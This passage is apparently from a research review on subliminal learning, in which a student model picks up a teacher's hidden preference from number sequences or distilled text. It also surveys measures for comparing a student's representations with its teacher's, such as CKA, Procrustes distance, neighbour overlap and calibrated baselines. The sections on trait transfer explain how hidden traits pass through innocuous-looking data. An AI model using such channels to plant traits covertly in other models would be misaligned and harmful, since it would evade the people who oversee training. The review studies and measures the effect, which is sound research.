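Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. In a trained student, resetting the activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. The vector therefore accounts for much of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

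Traits often fail to transfer between models, perhaps because the same concept can correspond to different directions in each model, and adding those directions can have different side effects. Blank and colleagues took trait vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B and tested whether they helped each model predict text from a teacher with that trait. Vectors generally worked best on text from the model they came from, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers generated by Qwen. For two OLMo models from the same family, each model's own vectors also helped it predict the other's text.

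The student may acquire something broader than the teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students still named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested sets of 30 related traits on students that shared their teacher's base model. In 75.3% of cases, the student's probability rose more for some other trait than for the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green. Even with identical starting weights, a student can move towards its teacher without reproducing what the teacher learned.

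Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires both low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train small matrices alongside them, and an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small model without either, using ordinary gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. They also questioned some of the evidence for the steering account. Teachers whose vectors worked better transmitted more, but they also had stronger preferences, and the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for preference strength.

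### Transfer without a shared start

Tang and colleagues studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models with published training histories. Their main finding was that transfer occurred between models that shared neither weights nor training data.

Their first experiments followed the number-sequence design. A student counted as successful if it had a higher probability of naming the target animal than every control student did. Its gain was the increase in that probability over the control with matching settings. "Starting weights" here means the random weights before pretraining.

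| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
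| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every condition produced more successful students than chance would explain. When both properties differed in Pythia, 5,010 students succeeded, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the medians in the table leave out the students that failed, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than those medians.

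These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for a helpful first step but doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met. The theorem applies only to the two rows with the same pretrained model, because it requires the student and teacher to have the same weights when the teacher's new training and the student's distillation begin. Two Pythia models with the same initial random weights but different data orders have already diverged by then. In OLMo, sharing only the initial random weights gave no visible advantage over sharing nothing. Sharing the pretrained model made transfer much more frequent and much larger in both families.

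The results do contradict the stronger claim that students can't acquire traits from a different base model. The disagreement may come partly from the models and the amount of training. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, which is not instruction-tuned. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often required enough training to damage the student's general language ability, though OLMo students were barely affected.

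Some of the signal also lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only those frequencies. Students of the same model as the teacher kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Number preferences may not carry over between models, however. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) found that the numbers that best instilled an animal preference varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe with a different seed or data order.

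In a second set of experiments, which used on-policy distillation on ordinary text, it mattered less whether the student and teacher shared a base model. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, the student's preference increased more than it did with a teacher built on the student's own base model.

But on-policy distillation gives the student much more than numbers. The teacher assigns a probability to "bear" at every position, and a teacher that prefers bears will often make that probability higher. To test the effect of this, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Transfer within a single model fell sharply but did not disappear, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary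 imitation of visible preferences, though the experiment covered too few model pairs to establish this for all 26.

Subliminal learning is therefore a poor test of common origin, because it can occur between unrelated models and be weak between identical ones. When Tang and colleagues used the same early checkpoint of a Pythia model as both teacher and student, the number sequences transmitted very little of the teacher's near-perfect preference for the target animal. Transfer rose sharply only at later checkpoints.

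### Does reasoning transfer better between relatives?

Some evidence suggests that reasoning also transfers better between related models. *CompassOPD* (2026) compares two teachers for a Qwen3-4B student under on-policy distillation. The student's reasoning accuracy kept improving with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, but levelled off after limited early gains with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, even though the student had first trained on text from that teacher. A much weaker Qwen3.5 teacher produced similar gains, so the teacher's ability doesn't seem to have been the main constraint.

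This is evidence about model families rather than shared weights. The Qwen3 teacher and student have different shapes, and models in one family also tend to share training data and a writing style.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that students can inherit a teacher's strengths and weaknesses across model families. A Qwen3-8B student trained on explanations from an over-specialized version of Intern-S1-mini did well on the specialist task and badly elsewhere, as its teacher did. But Intern-S1-mini's developers describe it as built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The student and teacher may therefore have started from the same weights, so the result is weak evidence for inheritance across families.

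### Comparing updates and paths between models

When two models are known to share starting weights, comparing their updates is more informative than comparing their final weights. Each update is the model's final weights minus the starting weights, and the two updates are compared by taking the cosine between them. The subtraction removes everything the models inherited, so a high cosine means that training changed them in similar ways. This check still needs a control student, because any two models trained on lists of numbers may change in similar ways regardless of their teachers' preferences.

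A student's update can also reveal its trait without access to the teacher or the training data. Amjith and colleagues projected students' updates onto the vocabulary to see which words the updates promoted. With this "weight lens", they identified the trait of nearly every student.

Another check follows the straight line between two models of the same shape:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_student + αθ_teacher

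One measures the loss of each intermediate network as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss never rises much above its values at the two ends, the models have linear mode connectivity. A large rise is called a barrier. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on the same data in different orders. In their larger networks, copies that shared only their random initialization usually had a barrier between them, but copies that also shared a short period of training did not. A shared initialization was therefore not enough to ensure linear mode connectivity in those networks either.

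*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites this work in arguing that networks must start out very similar to develop the internal structures that subliminal learning needs. Tang and colleagues' results count against a strict version of that argument, but the larger effects they found within a single model are consistent with a weaker version.

Two models can compute the same way and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Its input weights are 1 and −1, as are its output weights. Swapping the units changes both pairs to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Nothing makes independently trained networks put their units in the same order, so a barrier between them may partly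 reflect this arbitrary ordering. The absence of a barrier is better evidence that two networks share a history, but it doesn't establish that they produce their outputs through the same causal steps.

GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 have different depths, so their full sets of weights can't be linearly interpolated directly. But each of DistilGPT-2's six layers was initialized from a GPT-2 layer of the same shape, and the distance between the two layers' weights measures how far training moved the copy. If it moved only slightly, similar activations in the two models would come mostly from the shared initialization.

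## Measuring similarity layer by layer

Researchers can compare the activations of any student and teacher by running both models on the same inputs, whereas comparing weights requires layers of the same shape. They usually reduce the comparison to one number for each pair of layers, most often linear CKA.

### Three measures

To compute linear CKA, one runs the same n inputs through both models. The teacher's activations at one layer form a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. The student's activations form a matrix Y. After subtracting the mean from every column,

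CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed this measure, CKA, for neural networks and gave another way to interpret it. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between the teacher's representations of each pair of inputs, so it shows which inputs the teacher represents similarly. YYᵀ is the same table for the student. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. The tables are the same size even if the layers have different widths, so CKA can compare the layers without matching the teacher's dimensions to the student's.

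Besides rotations and uniform rescaling, CKA ignores reflections, the order of the neurons, and any constant vector added to every row, which centring removes. Unlike CCA, it changes when activations are stretched along a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity for two reasons. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, however good or bad the match. Scale also seems to carry information, since networks trained from different random initial weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

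Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of points can be rotated onto the other. After centring both matrices and scaling each to a Frobenius norm of 1, it is

d² = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖₍*₎

where Q may include reflections and ‖·‖₍*₎ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one layer is narrower, adding columns of zeros makes the widths equal. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to about 1.41.

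Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only local structure. For each input, one finds the k inputs with the closest vectors in the teacher, does the same in the student, and counts how many appear in both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

CKA is convenient for a first look at many pairs of layers, and it allows comparison with most published results. It is less suitable for arranging many students or checkpoints by distance because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two models can each look close to a third but very far from each other. Procrustes distance satisfies the inequality and gives more weight than CKA to directions with little variance. Neighbour overlap is useful when a few large directions or extreme inputs dominate the other scores. However, it depends on k and on how densely the inputs cover the space, and it doesn't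 measure how inputs that aren't neighbours are arranged.

### Choices that change the score

The inputs should cover whatever the comparison is about, because narrow data can hide differences, as with the stop signs. For on-policy distillation, text written by the student is a natural choice because the student trained on such text.

A language model produces a vector for every token, so the next choice is how to turn each text into rows of the matrix. Faumi and Sumanathilaka averaged the vectors over each text, which favours features that persist throughout it. In a text of 100 tokens, a feature active at only one token contributes a hundredth of its size to the average, so it has one ten-thousandth of the variance of an equally large feature active at every token. Averaging therefore almost hides the activations at the last token, which the model needs to complete a sentence with the right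 name. One can instead use only the last token, or give every token its own row. If every token has its own row, estimates of uncertainty should resample whole texts, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

The formula above is also biased upwards when there are few inputs. Every input has a large dot product with itself in both models, so the diagonals of the two tables agree even if the models are unrelated. For independent random representations, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the effective number of dimensions:

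d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. With 1,000 inputs and 768 dimensions of equal variance, two unrelated sets of random vectors would score about 0.43. Trained networks usually concentrate their variance in far fewer dimensions, and with d = 20 the score would be only 0.02.

A debiased estimator corrects for this by setting the diagonals to zero. Let K and L be the two tables after that step, and let 1 be a vector of ones. The debiased version then replaces the squared norm in the numerator with

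H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n−2)] / (n(n−3))

and the denominator with √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The extra terms take care of the centring. For unrelated representations, the result is close to zero and can be slightly negative.

The name "CKA" doesn't specify any of this. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 versions of CKA in five public code repositories. The versions gave widely varying scores for the same pair of datasets, and there was no simple way to convert one version's scores to another's.

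The last choice is which layers to compare. Layers can be matched by index, which pairs the student's layer 3 with the teacher's layer 3, or by relative depth, which pairs layers that are the same fraction of the way through their models. With layers counted from 0, relative depth pairs DistilGPT-2's layers 0 to 5 with GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. Comparing all 72 pairs avoids this choice and shows which teacher layer each student layer matches best. But picking the best match for each layer raises the average score, so a control student's layers would need to be matched the same way.

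### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka used debiased linear CKA on 1,000 short stories of 64 to 256 tokens. They compared the models under both kinds of matching. (Their text names teacher layers 7 and 9 where their formula and logit-lens results have 6 and 8.)

| | Matched by relative depth | Matched by index |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, early layers | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| CKA, middle layers | 0.967 | 0.908 |
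| CKA, late layers | 0.790 | 0.314 |
| CKA, mean | 0.921 | 0.752 |
| Cosine between attention patterns, mean | 0.894 | 0.631 |

The student's last layer resembles the teacher's last layer much more than it resembles the teacher's layer 5. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the teacher's sequence of representations into fewer steps, rather than stopping halfway. That is a reasonable description of the scores, but it doesn't show that the student learned the sequence by imitation. Both last layers have to prepare a prediction of the next token, which would make them somewhat alike anyway. The student's layers also started as copies of teacher layers at similar depths, and the study has no control student trained without the teacher's outputs for comparison. Despite the mean CKA of 0.921, the student's perplexity on the same stories was 17.55, compared with 11.54 for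 the teacher.

The paper's other measurements suggest that the student reaches its prediction earlier. The logit lens applies a model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Accuracy is how often the resulting most likely token is correct. With layers matched by relative depth, the student's accuracy was between 1.13 and 2.10 times the teacher's in the first five pairs, and 0.97 times in the last. The largest ratio, in the second pair, corresponds to a difference of only 3.9 percentage points because both models were rarely right that early. With layers matched by index, the ratio reached 3.95 at layer 4. By the paper's own definition, a ratio above 1 means that the student was ahead, although the paper describes the student as underperforming in this comparison.

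A layer that scores low on the logit lens may still hold the relevant information, but in a form that only later layers convert into the coordinates of the output matrix. The results are therefore evidence about how far each model has progressed towards a readable prediction, and they show a difference that the high CKA scores in the early and middle layers would not suggest.

The attention patterns agree with the CKA results. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared each student head's full table of attention weights between tokens with that of the matched teacher head. With layers matched by relative depth, the cosine similarity for individual heads ranged from 0.610 to 0.993. Heads can be matched by number here because the student's heads began as copies of the teacher's. Some of the similarity is built in, since no head in a GPT-2 model can attend to later tokens. Layer 1 showed a clear difference,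 as the student's heads gave about 36% of their attention to the previous token, compared with about 24% for the teacher's.

### One student and six possible teachers

A second set of scores shows how similar a student and its teachers can be before distillation begins. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between the student DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its six teachers to choose which layers to use in training. The inputs were the student's own answers to 192 maths, coding and logic prompts. They sampled up to 128 tokens from each answer and treated each token as a row, for a total of 24,568 rows. All seven models have 28 layers, so matching layers by index is the same as matching them by relative depth.

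Three of the teachers, including JustRL from the previous section, have 1.5 billion parameters and come from the student's lineage. Their mean CKA with the student was between 0.987 and 0.992 over the first 25 layers, and between 0.886 and 0.930 in the last layer. The student had not yet imitated any of these models, so a similarly high score after distillation would be very weak evidence that imitation had made the internals alike.

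The other three teachers have 7 billion parameters. Their similarity to the student dropped to about 0.12 at layer 13, was high again by layer 21, and fell to between 0.536 and 0.635 in the last layer. One of these teachers is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the other two are further-trained versions of it, so the three curves don't independently confirm the pattern.

Much of the drop came from a few dimensions with very large activations. Fang and colleagues repeated the calculation after setting the top 1% of dimensions in each layer to zero (15 in the smaller models and 36 in the larger ones). The 7B teachers still scored lowest at layer 13, but those scores rose to between 0.430 and 0.451. For the 1.5B teachers, similarity in the last layer rose to between 0.948 and 0.976, and the lowest points moved to layers 18, 19 and 22.

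Masking shows whether a conclusion depends on the large dimensions, but it doesn't give the "true" similarity, because those dimensions may matter to the computation. Here, the difference in the middle layers remains after masking, but the 1.5B teachers' differences no longer appear concentrated in the last layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report no masked scores for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, so it is unclear how much a few large dimensions contribute to the scores of 0.314 and 0.790.

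### A high score with information missing

A CKA score can be almost perfect even when the student has lost important information. Suppose a teacher layer encodes the length of each of 1,000 texts and whether each one is a question. Let a and b be the respective lists of values, centred, scaled to unit norm and uncorrelated. The teacher's layer has the columns 10a and b. The student keeps only 10a, so it loses the information about which texts are questions.

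YᵀX then has the entries 100 and 0, so its squared norm is 10,000. XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, which gives a norm of √10,001, and the norm of YᵀY is 100. Therefore

CKA = 10,000 / (100 × √10,001) ≈ 0.99995

A linear probe could identify questions perfectly from the teacher's layer but would do no better than chance on the student's.

The score is so high because CKA squares the variances. If a student keeps some of the teacher's principal components exactly and drops the rest,

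CKA = √(Σ_kept λᵢ² / Σ_all λᵢ²)

In the example, b has 1% of the variance of a, which becomes one part in 10,000 under the square root because the variances are squared. Procrustes distance doesn't square them and comes to about 0.10, which is still small but easier to notice. Neighbour overlap shows the loss clearly. If the lengths are evenly spread and half the texts are questions, a question's ten nearest neighbours in the teacher are all questions. In the student, they are the ten texts closest in length, and about half of those are not questions, so the two lists would share only about five texts.

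Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a similar effect in real networks. When they removed low-variance principal components from representations, CKA barely changed, even when the removal significantly reduced the accuracy of linear probes. This matters for distillation because a smaller student may have to drop some of what its teacher represents, and dropping low-variance directions barely lowers CKA.

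### Changing CKA without changing function

A low score can be just as misleading. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of representations, made a copy, and asked what happens to CKA when some of the points in the copy move a long way in one direction. If a share ρ of the points stays in place and the rest move ever further, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

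(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/s) × √d

where m is the mean of the points that stay, s is the average squared length of all the points, and d is the effective number of dimensions defined above.

This covers the case of a single outlier because, after centring, moving one point far away is equivalent to leaving it in place and moving all the others the opposite way. With 1,000 points, ρ is 0.001. If the outlier's original length was average and d is 25, CKA falls to about 0.005, even though the other 999 representations are unchanged. Procrustes distance fails in the same way, rising almost to its maximum. Neighbour overlap hardly changes, because the move affects only the outlier's neighbour list and the few lists that included it.

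The formula also covers points that fall into two separate groups, such as two classes of images. Moving the groups apart can lower CKA even when the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margins. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move, the move doesn't affect anything later in the network. The argument applies less directly to GPT-2, where each component normalizes the residual stream before using it. A very large shift would shrink everything else in the normalized vector, so other weights would have to compensate.

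Davari and colleagues also trained networks to reach chosen CKA values while preserving their outputs, and could make the score high or low without substantially changing the models' behaviour. Nobody trains ordinary students to reach a chosen CKA value, so the result doesn't show how often CKA is wrong in practice. But outliers do distort scores in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work on large image models in which a small number of dominant inputs made many late layers appear nearly identical to one another. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs is a quick way to check for this.

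### Which measures track function?

Every similarity measure misses some differences, so researchers have tried to choose between measures empirically. Ding and colleagues compared representations from different layers and training runs of BERT. Probe accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the random seed, so a useful measure should give larger distances between layers than between seeds. They checked whether each measure's distances ranked in the same order as the differences in probe accuracy. On both language tasks, CKA and Procrustes distance did better than a weighted form of CCA.

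Larger tests have not found a measure that is best overall. The ReSi benchmark, described in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten training runs for each combination. One of its tests checks whether a measure ranks the 45 possible pairs of runs in the same order as their differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. How well a measure does depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also finds that measures often disagree about the same pair of models. High CKA with low neighbour overlap, for example, suggests that the models share their large-scale structure but differ in finer distinctions.

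*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity, in a stricter sense, is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. In the limit, this stricter sense requires the two representations to be equally useful for reconstructing the input. A student that has lost b doesn't meet that standard, whatever its CKA. The paper's functional similarity also concerns what a predictor could extract from a layer, so it has the same limit as a linear probe.

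Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. A similarity profile is therefore most useful for finding layers to examine more closely.

Earlier work on distillation often looked for signs of the teacher's internals in the student's behaviour instead of using these scores. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared distilled image classifiers with students of the same architecture trained independently. In one experiment, images successfully altered to fool a particular teacher also fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48–52% of the time. In another, the teacher had learned to ignore changes in colour.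 It gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured version 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independent student and 82.1% for a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities but never shown recoloured images in training. The distilled student's advantage shrank considerably when the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so it came largely from that teacher rather than from distillation in general. The effects were weaker between different kinds of network. When a vision transformer taught a convolutional network, images designed to fool the teacher fooled distilled and independent students about equally often.

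## Setting a baseline from independently trained networks

Faumi and Sumanathilaka report a mean CKA of 0.921 between DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. That would be impressive if unrelated language models usually scored 0.2, but not if they usually scored 0.9. A similarity score therefore needs two baselines. The first is the score two models would get by chance if their representations were unrelated. The second is the score of networks that learned the same task without imitating each other. The second can be much higher, because networks that learn from similar data tend to develop some of the same features.

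### What networks learn independently

Interpretability researchers call this tendency universality. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed its strong form in 2020, speculating that the same features and circuits form in many different models.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) made an early comparison of four image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. All four were between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate. For each unit in one network, the study found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some units had almost perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first layer had none with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

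A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network spreads over several units. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the early layers a few units were enough, on average 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, predictions were poor even without a limit on the number of units, and it is unclear whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting procedure had failed. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but use different axes within them.

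Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did a similar comparison on language models. They used replications of GPT-2 in two sizes, with five random seeds for each size, and correlated the activations of MLP neurons over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates in the other model, even an unremarkable neuron will find a fairly good match. They therefore subtracted a baseline:

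excess correlation = (highest correlation with any neuron in the other model) − (highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons from one of its layers)

They averaged this over the four other models and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one medium-sized GPT-2 passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the teacher in the running example. The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers that could be years.

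The models shared their architecture and training data, so conditions were close to ideal for finding matches. They may still have had much in common despite the low percentages, because a measure that ignores rotations, such as CKA, can be high even when no individual neurons match. But the low percentages make neuron matching a demanding test for a student that started from fresh weights. If 30% of such a student's neurons had counterparts in its GPT-2 teacher, ordinary convergence would be an unlikely explanation. The same result would be much harder to interpret for DistilGPT-2, because its neurons began as copies of the teacher's.

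Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also compare the features that sparse autoencoders extract, as in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). One method is to train an autoencoder on each model and pair features whose activations correlate across the same text. The autoencoders add a source of variation because they also start from random weights. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained from different seeds share only part of their features. It also cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the features that rarely recur across seeds are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. This resembles what Li and colleagues found for units in 2015.

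A feature that appears in the teacher's autoencoder but not in the student's may therefore be missing only from the autoencoder. Training two autoencoders on the teacher alone gives the relevant baseline. If they share 60% of their features, a 55% overlap between teacher and student would be weak evidence of any difference between the models. (Both numbers are invented.)

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

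*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, objective and kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where images and text correspond to shadows of the same world.

Their main measure was nearest-neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's among the images.

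Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They use the third reason to answer an objection that also applies to distillation, which is that networks can agree on the training data and still have different internals.

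The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences. With 1,024 image–caption pairs and 10 neighbours, we would expect unrelated models to overlap by 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The score is about 16 times chance, but most neighbours still differ.

If the hypothesis is right, distillation can make a student resemble its teacher simply by making it more capable. A distilled student usually performs better than one trained without a teacher, so it should also resemble capable models it never imitated. Comparing it only with an undistilled student can't separate this effect from imitation of its teacher.

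*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis because similarity scores depend on how representations vary together, which doesn't determine what those representations are about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. For example, a unit that is active for every stop sign could represent redness or shape, and agreement between two models doesn't show which. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

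### Calibrating against chance

Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers compute the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two problems that make larger models look more alike. The first is that ordinary CKA is biased upward, especially for wider models. The second arises when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

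To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues estimate chance by shuffling. They keep one model's inputs in order, shuffle the other's so that the rows no longer correspond, and recompute the score, typically 200 times. If c is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is

s′ = max(0, (s − c)/(1 − c))

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.50, while a perfect score stays at 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each round of shuffling has to apply the same shuffle to every layer and recompute the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum doesn't fully remove the inflation.

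The shuffle also has to preserve any grouping in the data. If each row is one token in a language model comparison, shuffling rows individually would treat neighbouring tokens as unrelated and could set the threshold too low. Shuffling whole texts as blocks avoids this, provided the texts have equal numbers of tokens.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that is sensitive to distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

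The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs they represent as close to each other. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours. If the hypothesis is correct, neighbour overlap between a student and its teacher needs a baseline from independently trained networks even more than CKA does, because capable models would share many neighbours even without distillation.

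### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the case against global convergence is weaker than it looks. The expected CKA after shuffling is √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the two layers' effective numbers of dimensions. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the pair with the largest expected CKA after shuffling, even if another pair has the highest real score.

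This can reverse a trend. Suppose a small language model has a maximum CKA of 0.50 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a maximum of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated one, perhaps only because one of its other layers has many dimensions.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA, averaged over 17 vision models:

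| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster with model size than the threshold did. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The trend in debiased CKA, which already corrects for chance, also changed little. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

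The evidence for convergence is also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Normalizing the activations differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models share relations between inputs at both local and global scales, but agree less on distances. Its global measure connects all the inputs in each model by the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links connected an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of the evidence from this global measure is also local.

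Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs a study uses. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept 10 neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so overlap depends on finer distinctions. Overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed. A baseline from one study can therefore be reused in another only if the models, the inputs and the number of neighbours are comparable.

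Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 using debiased CKA on 1,000 stories, with the layers matched in advance. Their score of 0.921 is far above chance. Shuffled scores would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0014 by Shi and colleagues' formula. But independently trained networks can also score far above chance, so the score doesn't show what distillation contributed.

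### Control students

To measure the effect of distillation, researchers can train two control networks and compare both controls and the distilled student with the teacher. The controls have the student's architecture and training data but are trained without the teacher's outputs. One starts from the same weights as the student, and the other from new random weights.

Here is an invented example for a student that started with some of its teacher's layers:

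| Model compared with the teacher | CKA (invented) |
|---|---|
| Control student from fresh weights | 0.70 |
| Control student from the same starting weights | 0.88 |
| Distilled student | 0.92 |

The distilled student scores 0.22 above the fresh control. The starting weights account for 0.18 of this, which appears even without distillation, and the teacher's outputs account for the other 0.04. A researcher with only the fresh control would have credited the full 0.22 to distillation, more than five times its actual contribution.

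For DistilGPT-2, the first control would start with the same six layers copied from GPT-2 and train on OpenWebText with ordinary next-token prediction. The second would start from random weights and train the same way. Measuring the copied layers before any training would also show how much of the similarity was there from the start.

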